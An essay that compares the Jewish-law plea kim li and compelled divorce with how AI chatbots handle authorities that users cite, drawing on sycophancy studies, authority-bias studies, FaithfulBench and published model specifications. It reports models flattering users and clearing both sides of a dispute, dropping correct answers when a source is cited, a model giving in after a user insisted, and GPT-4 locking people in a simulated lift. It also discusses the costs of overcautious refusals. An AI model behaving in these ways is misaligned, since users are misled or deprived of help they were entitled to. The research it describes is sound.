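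Moshe Silberg, an Israeli Supreme Court judge who wrote about family law, pointed out in 1957 that if courts followed Sofer, they could almost never order compulsion. In most of the important cases where a husband is obliged to divorce, at least some authority forbids compelling him. Silberg took comfort that Sofer's view was the opinion of one man, or a few, and that other decisors disagreed.

Like Eybeschütz's warning about monetary law, this objection shows that the rule has terrible results but not where the reasoning goes wrong.

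Herzog argued that Sofer had misunderstood why a compelled divorce is valid. In the law of sales, a man forced to sell his field at a fair price has made a valid sale, because under pressure he makes up his mind to sell, and he loses nothing. The Rashbam had explained compelled divorce the same way. The wife hates her husband and won't live with him whatever happens, so he loses nothing by divorcing her, and he makes up his mind to do it.

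On this account, the divorce's validity under Torah law doesn't depend on the duty to obey the sages, so a disagreement among them doesn't undermine it. Herzog thought that Maimonides agreed, and had mentioned the husband's wish to keep the commandments only to meet an extra requirement added by the rabbis. Herzog also questioned why a husband should be able to plead kim li in a divorce, which isn't a monetary matter.

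Herzog's reading of Maimonides is debatable, since Maimonides bases his explanation on the wish to keep the commandments and doesn't mention forced sales in that passage. But Herzog's argument doesn't depend on Maimonides. The Tosafists offered another explanation, based on the general rule that unspoken thoughts have no legal effect, and the Israeli rabbi David Bass has used it against Sofer. If the husband says "I am willing", his private doubts about whether to obey the Rosh or Mordechai don't matter.

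There are at least three explanations of compelled divorce, and Sofer's argument works with only one of them. He also said that his generation couldn't decide between the great medieval authorities, which makes it hard for him to rely on that one. A cautious judge could still refuse to compel a divorce because Maimonides may be right and he doesn't want to risk adultery. But that wouldn't support Sofer's stronger claim that the woman is certainly still married.

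### A husband who found his own dissent

Herzog and Silberg didn't persuade everybody. In the mid-1960s Yosef Cohen, a judge in Jerusalem, heard the claim of a wife whose husband had been hospitalized four times for mental illness, with long healthy periods in between. Citing Sofer, he dismissed it, reasoning that judges should respect even the smallest minority that opposed compulsion. Zerach Warhaftig found only thirty cases in more than twenty years in which Israeli rabbinical courts ordered compulsion and sought the husband's imprisonment.

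Sofer can't be responsible for all of this. Rabbis had been reluctant to compel divorces long before him, for fear of permitting adultery. But he had more influence in those decades because imprisonment was nearly the only sanction Israeli law offered, and the courts could use it only after an explicit order of compulsion, which is what Sofer warned against.

In 2008 two judges of the rabbinical appeal court, Izirer and Sherman, applied his argument in a way that Radzyner calls especially troubling. A regional court had ordered a man imprisoned until he divorced his wife. He then produced a ruling from a private ultra-Orthodox court that said nobody could compel him. The two judges held that there was now a disagreement about compulsion, so the order couldn't stand.

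This husband got a ruling about his own case from judges whom his wife presumably hadn't chosen, so he didn't need to find a book that supported him. In money cases, most authorities require two decisors, and a defendant can't usually create the disagreement himself. If one sympathetic court is enough to block a divorce, the wife's rights depend on whether her husband can find such a court.

The appeal judges might answer that they weren't rewarding the husband. If a compelled divorce would be void, imprisoning him would only make his wife wrongly think she was free. This follows if they accept Sofer's argument in its widest form. Under Elyashiv's reading, they could have asked whether the private court's opinion had any real support among decisors, and gone ahead if it didn't.

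Other changes have made the argument less important. A 1995 law gave the courts further sanctions they can use whenever they order a divorce, even without an order of compulsion. Sofer wrote about compulsion, so a judge who accepts his view can still declare that a husband is obliged to divorce and put pressure on him in other ways, unless the judge also agrees with Halperin.

The question came up again in the Netanya regional court in 2011. Two of the three judges, Michael Amos and Shneur Pardes, held that a husband was obliged to divorce his wife on several grounds taken together, above all that she found him repulsive. The third, Ariel Yanai, dissented, arguing that a husband possesses himself and his own will, and that courts don't follow the majority against a possessor. He concluded that a husband can plead kim li against a divorce just as Simeon can against a debt. Yanai applied this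 even to a declaration that the husband is obliged to divorce.

Yanai made one exception, for rulings that Karo or Isserles had included in the Shulchan Aruch. This would limit the plea, but Radzyner finds it hard to reconcile with Yanai's own sources. Yanai relied on the Shakh's strict book about compelled divorce, which the Shakh opens by declaring that Karo and Isserles were wrong about one of the cases in which they allowed compulsion.

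Amos replied that Yanai was throwing out the Torah's command to follow the majority because of an explanation Maimonides gave for something else. He listed leading authorities who followed the majority even in compelled divorces. In 2019 another Netanya judge, Pinchas Mundshein, asked where the limit would be if judges had to respect every lone opinion, and who could weigh one decisor's greatness against another's.

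Radzyner concludes that only a small minority of Israel's state rabbinical judges now hold the strict view. It is more common in some private courts, whose judges accuse the state courts of improperly forcing husbands to divorce. Abraham Gestetner, who heads a court in Monsey, New York, argues that a husband can plead kim li, that the judges must raise the plea for him, and that a divorce compelled against even a single opinion is void. Some rabbis may therefore still regard a woman as married even though she has a bill of divorce from a state court.

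Ze'ev Falk, a scholar of Jewish family law, suggested in 1973 that couples could deal with this as litigants do in money cases. In the marriage contract, the groom would accept whatever law the court might later apply and waive the kim li plea in advance. If the only obstacle is his right to rely on a minority opinion, he can presumably waive it. The clause would also help with Sofer's argument, because the husband would have agreed beforehand whose opinion to obey. But it can't guarantee that he will be willing when he hands over the bill of divorce, and a rabbi who thinks he must be willing then may not accept a promise made years earlier. Shapira, who says that a husband possesses himself, is one of the most prominent opponents of prenuptial agreements meant to stop husbands from refusing a divorce.

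## Favourable authorities and unequal defaults in AI systems

A person in a dispute can ask an AI chatbot who is right and mention an expert who agrees with him. Researchers have tested how the underlying models respond, but their studies don't discuss kim li, so any lesson from the plea for AI is an inference.

Suppose a tenant moves out after four years, and her landlord keeps $600 of her deposit to repaint the walls. They agree that the paint faded under normal use, but they disagree, as lawyers do, about whether a tenant must pay for repainting after four years. The landlord asks a chatbot whether he may keep the money, and mentions a property lawyer who says he may. The tenant later asks the same chatbot whether she can get the money back, and mentions a tenants' handbook that calls fading ordinary wear.

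If the chatbot accepts whatever authority the user cites, it tells the landlord that the $600 is his and the tenant that it is hers, and neither sees the other's conversation.

A court that accepted the kim li plea would give the landlord and the tenant one answer. Because the landlord has the money, he could rely on his lawyer to keep it (if the lawyer counted as a decisor), but the tenant could not use her handbook to take it from him. She would be present to object, and he could cite only authorities that the accepted codes and customs still allowed. Kim li is therefore no precedent for a chatbot that agrees with both of them, because the chatbot also encourages the claimant, which the plea never does.

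### Agreeing with both sides

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree with him too readily. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum had blamed him. This could be flattery, or the models may have more lenient standards than the forum.

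*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would clear both people in the same quarrel. It took 1,591 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models were then given both versions and had to answer only whether the writer was at fault. On average, they cleared both people in 48 per cent of the quarrels. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for a small Llama model.

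The test has some weaknesses. GPT-4o may have made the people at fault sound more sympathetic than they would have made themselves. Clearing both people was also the only way for a model to answer that nobody was to blame, so some of those answers may not have been favouritism. The deposit would be a cleaner test, because the $600 has to go to somebody. The Reddit writers also weren't citing lawyers, so the study measures how far models favour the person asking, but not how much citing an authority adds to that.

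Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs, comparing the consumer apps with the APIs that developers use to build a model into their own software. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of quarrels through the API but in only 43 per cent through the app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused these differences. If the landlord uses his letting agent's software and the tenant uses an app on her phone, the same underlying model may treat them differently.

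Simple remedies have had mixed results. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the questions in the third person, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and a large Llama model's rate hardly changed. Models also accept a user's framing of a quarrel without questioning it, and asking for two opposite perspectives worked better on this problem. On posts whose writers the forum had blamed, GPT-4o normally accepted the writer's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did. Asking for opposite perspectives cut the gap to 16 points.

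The researchers worried that users may not want two opposing answers, especially on sensitive subjects. That worry is reasonable when the user is grieving or ashamed, but it is much weaker in a dispute over a deposit, because a tenant considering suing needs to know what the landlord will argue.

### Adding an expert's name

The landlord does more than state his own opinion. He cites a lawyer, and several studies suggest that this can have a large effect.

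Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave eleven models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, medicine and law. After each question they added a line saying, without giving reasons, that a certain person thought a particular answer was correct. For the law questions, which came from university exams, this person was an undergraduate, a third-year law student, a law clerk or a senior legal counsel.

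Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, got 46 per cent of the law questions right without any hint. It got 98 per cent right when the senior counsel endorsed the correct answer, and 6 per cent when the senior counsel endorsed a wrong one. A wrong hint from an undergraduate lowered its score only to 31 per cent. The two middle ranks were slightly out of order for this model, but across models and subjects, wrong hints generally did more harm when they came from more senior people. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others.

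*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same pattern in three small models answering medical questions. It traced the pattern to a late stage of processing, where information about the correct answer fades, and more so when the speaker ranks higher. Step-by-step reasoning only partly restored that information.

Users can claim expertise for themselves or attribute an answer to someone else. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared the two on trivia questions. In one version, a note said that a "verified source" gave a wrong answer, and in the other, the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. The verified source made seven of the eight models abandon between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had otherwise got right, and it had more effect than the self-described expert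 on most models. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers in either version.

Kumar and Chopra also examined the internals of some of the open models and found that deference to a source and deference to a user are partly separate. Suppressing one had much less effect on the other. So a company could train its model to stop agreeing with the landlord's own opinions and still have one that defers when he quotes a lawyer.

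These experiments used questions with a known right answer, whereas lawyers disagree about the paint. Moving towards an expert's opinion is not always a mistake, because a senior lawyer's view is some evidence about the law. Gemma's score rose greatly when the senior counsel was right. Moving towards the opinion of the landlord's expert is a problem because the landlord chose that expert.

Suppose that lawyers independently get questions like this right 70 per cent of the time, and that the landlord and the tenant are equally likely to be right beforehand. If the landlord asks one lawyer at random and she supports him, the chance that he is right rises to 70 per cent. But suppose he asks five and mentions only one who supports him. If he is right, at least one of the five will almost certainly support him. If he is wrong, there is still an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. The chance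 that he is right therefore rises only to about 55 per cent, so the citation gives the chatbot very little evidence.

Solomon Luria complained that litigants chose whichever authority suited them, and this is the objection that matters to anyone trying to estimate who is right. The Rosh's version of the rule avoids the problem because it treats disagreement among authorities only as a sign that the law is in doubt. A chatbot could likewise treat the landlord's citation only as a sign that it should look for the opposing view before answering.

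The AI system could then give the landlord and the tenant the same account of the law, which is that lawyers disagree about repainting after four years. It could add which view the local courts follow, if it has that information. A statute or a line of decisions would have roughly the same role here as the Shulchan Aruch has in a Sephardi court. If the local courts have settled the question, the landlord shouldn't expect to win by arguing for the other view, even if the argument is interesting.

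The chatbot can still help either of them argue. It can write a letter that makes the landlord's best case and quotes his lawyer, then write an equally good one for the tenant. Human lawyers argue for whoever hires them. The chatbot misleads the landlord only if it also assures him that the law is on his side when it would assure the tenant of the opposite.

It is harder to give the landlord and tenant the same answer when they describe the wall differently, as when the landlord mentions holes that the tenant leaves out. It isn't sycophantic for a chatbot to answer them differently in that case. Maimonides's code forbids a judge to hear one litigant before the other arrives, but a chatbot usually hears only one. The best it can do is probably to say which facts matter, for instance that the tenant's position would be worse if she had drilled into the plaster.

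### Choices that affect only the user

The deposit dispute is difficult because one person's favourable authority costs another person money. Many questions about authority affect only the person asking. For example, if a user follows a rabbi who permits a certain food, a chatbot can plan her meals by his rulings even if most rabbis are stricter, because nobody else loses anything. She has a better claim to choose her authority than the landlord does.

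Her case is closer to Catholic probabilism than to kim li, which applies only to money. But a chatbot is helping her live by a ruling she has already accepted, so it doesn't need to decide whether the food is permitted or whether her rabbi is right.

The model does need to know what the user's tradition teaches. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give advice that fits the user's professed faith. It put 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, including secular philosophy, to five models, and the user pushed back once after the model's first answer. Two models, one of them among the five tested, scored the advice from −1 to +1 against the tradition's own texts.

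Advice to Catholics and Sunni Muslims scored −0.03 on average when the model was not told the user's religion. One line saying that the user was a practising believer raised the score to 0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to 0.71. Most of the problem was therefore that the models lacked information about whom they were advising.

In one of the six kinds of pushback, the user cited a false authority, such as a misquoted teaching or a supposed ruling from within the tradition. This was the only kind that did not, on the whole, make the advice worse. Score changes ranged from +0.07 for Claude Sonnet 5 to −0.09 for Qwen3-235B. Although insisting adds no new reason, it lowered scores the most, by 0.16 to 0.62.

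This seems inconsistent with the trivia experiments, where a supposed source was so effective, but the two studies used different models. The trivia test also presented the false source before the model first answered, whereas the religious users brought theirs up only after the model had given its advice. A model that has just explained a teaching may more easily recognise a misquotation.

A false authority is also an easier case than the ones in which rabbis allow kim li, because Simeon's two decisors did write what he says they wrote. Kadous and colleagues mostly avoided disputes between genuine authorities. For the Protestant dilemmas, they worked out answers to 50 pastoral questions from the texts of seven Protestant traditions. The seven traditions gave the same practical advice on 78 per cent of the questions and disagreed in substance on 16 per cent. Kadous and colleagues left the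 disputed questions out of the scoring, and their guide sends users to their own church for an answer, much as a Jewish community might turn to its accepted local authority. The Jewish dilemmas drew on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century book on ethics, rather than the codes of monetary law.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to tell which choices affect only the user. In one dilemma, a Muslim employee has a client call during Friday congregational prayer and plans to pray alone at his desk. A model called Inkling explained the obligation correctly but added that only he could decide whether to put it off. Both judges marked the answer down for treating a binding duty as optional. But if he had a scholar who permitted him to put it off, the decision would seem to be his, since the duty is his own.

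In another dilemma, a user has betrayed a close friend's trust and wants to feel forgiven without going to the friend. Claude Sonnet 5 at first declined to help him do this, then agreed when he insisted. Here the friend has a claim, and even a counsellor who said that private remorse was enough couldn't forgive the user on the friend's behalf. The judges again compared the answer with the user's tradition, but the friend's claim would be a reason to object to it even if the user had no religion.

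### Who has to justify a change

The burden rule also treats the parties unequally, since it requires proof only from the party seeking to take money from the other. AI companies have written instructions for models that treat requests unequally in a similar way.

In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Claude's constitution*, a long statement of how its general-access models should behave. It does not apply to some specialised models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from "operators" who build products on it, and from users. Claude should look harder at an operator's or user's request to loosen its usual behaviour than at a request to be more careful. A user who wants Claude to leave out a detail about drug doses therefore has less to justify than one who wants a detail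 Claude would normally withhold.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) separates fixed root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a fixed safety rule takes priority. If a user asks the model to insult him for fun, it should generally do so, despite a default against abuse.

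Michael Abraham's practical argument for the burden rule helps explain Anthropic's approach. A liar may gain by claiming someone else's cloak, but the possessor gains nothing by inventing a claim to his own. Similarly, a person might lie about being a doctor to get information a model would otherwise withhold, but would seldom lie to get less. The model usually can't check either claim, so it makes sense to be warier of one made to get more information.

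In OpenAI's insult example, by contrast, the user doesn't have to prove anything to make the model depart from its default, because the default protects him and he can waive it, as Simeon can waive the kim li plea in an arbitration agreement. He can't waive the rule about bombs, because it protects other people. A burden of proof makes most sense for requests between these two, where the answer might harm someone else and the user's reason for asking matters.

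However, asking a model to be more careful can do harm. Suppose the landlord's letting agent runs a chatbot for tenants and instructs it never to discuss deposit disputes. The instruction gets less scrutiny because it restricts the model, but it favours the landlord. Anthropic's constitution reduces the harm by requiring Claude to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator wants, so that they can look elsewhere. Even so, the tenant wouldn't know that she might be owed $600.

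### Agreeing on what a rule means

Unequal defaults work only if models can tell which requests a rule covers, and written rules leave plenty of room for disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule about wanting only what benefits humanity, this happened in more than 85 per cent.

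The researchers borrowed two remedies from American law, one of which was to tell all five models to read the rule by the same method. They tried twelve methods, including a narrow reading based on the rule's words and a broad one based on its purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models usually agreed more with any set method than with none, but which methods helped depended on the rule.

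The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged the same conversations by all twelve methods, and their disagreement was scored from 0, when every method gives the same result, to 1, when they split evenly. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.265. When it was rewritten to say only that a reply must not promote or condone them, the score fell to 0.027.

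Most of the seven people who compared the best rewritten rules with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But a duty to oppose cruelty is more demanding than a duty not to promote it, since a reply that says nothing about cruelty satisfies the second and arguably breaks the first. The rewriting seems to have produced agreement partly by requiring less. He and colleagues also say that consistent judgments may still miss what the rule's author intended.

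A Sephardi court that follows Karo's code puts consistency ahead of accuracy, which may be good enough for a lawsuit. A chatbot developer also needs its model to behave predictably, but if a rule exists to prevent harm, consistently applying the wrong reading of it won't prevent that harm.

Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the five came from the Qwen family and two from Gemma. Models in the same family may share training data or methods. If they do, their votes are no more independent than those of decisors who copied from the same teacher.

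### Two differences from the burden rule

When a court wrongly leaves 1,000 coins with Simeon, Reuben loses exactly what Simeon keeps. A chatbot's refusal produces no matching gain. If it won't tell a parent which two medicines are dangerous together, the parent goes without the answer and nobody else gains it.

Suppose 1,000 people ask that question, 990 of them to avoid an accident and 10 to hurt someone. Even if the 10 can't find the answer elsewhere, refusing everyone is worth it only if each harm prevented is at least 99 times as bad as each refusal to an honest person. That might be true for some questions, but a developer has to make the comparison and can't assume that refusal needs no justification.

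Anthropic accepts that refusing has downsides. According to The Decoder, the constitution says that Claude should avoid "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" and treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. These downsides also limit any comparison with ritual law, because a person in doubt who chooses to be strict bears the consequences himself, whereas a developer who makes a model strict imposes them mainly on users.

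Sometimes it isn't clear which option is the cautious one. He and colleagues describe putting GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown over a deadly virus, apparently without knowing about it. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm. A court that leaves money with its current holder doesn't have this difficulty, because everyone can see who holds it.

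The other difference is that the developer chooses the default. Simeon already had the coins when the lawsuit began, so the judges did not decide who held them. An AI company can make its chatbot answer questions about deposits by default, in which case a letting agent has to ask for a restriction. Or it can make the chatbot tell users to see a lawyer by default, in which case someone has to ask for the chatbot to answer. The company's choice determines who must justify departing from the default, even when the tenant's question is the same.

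Companies can also change these settings quickly, and often out of public view. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model, while other labs keep theirs private. A user may therefore not know that she is asking for an exception, let alone what would justify one.

Rav Nachman and Rava disagreed about who was the claimant when a man had moved into someone else's house, so who is in possession isn't always obvious in Jewish law either. But neither rabbi owned the house, whereas a company that sets its model's defaults has an interest in where the burden falls, because it may be legally liable for the model's answers and may lose customers over its refusals.
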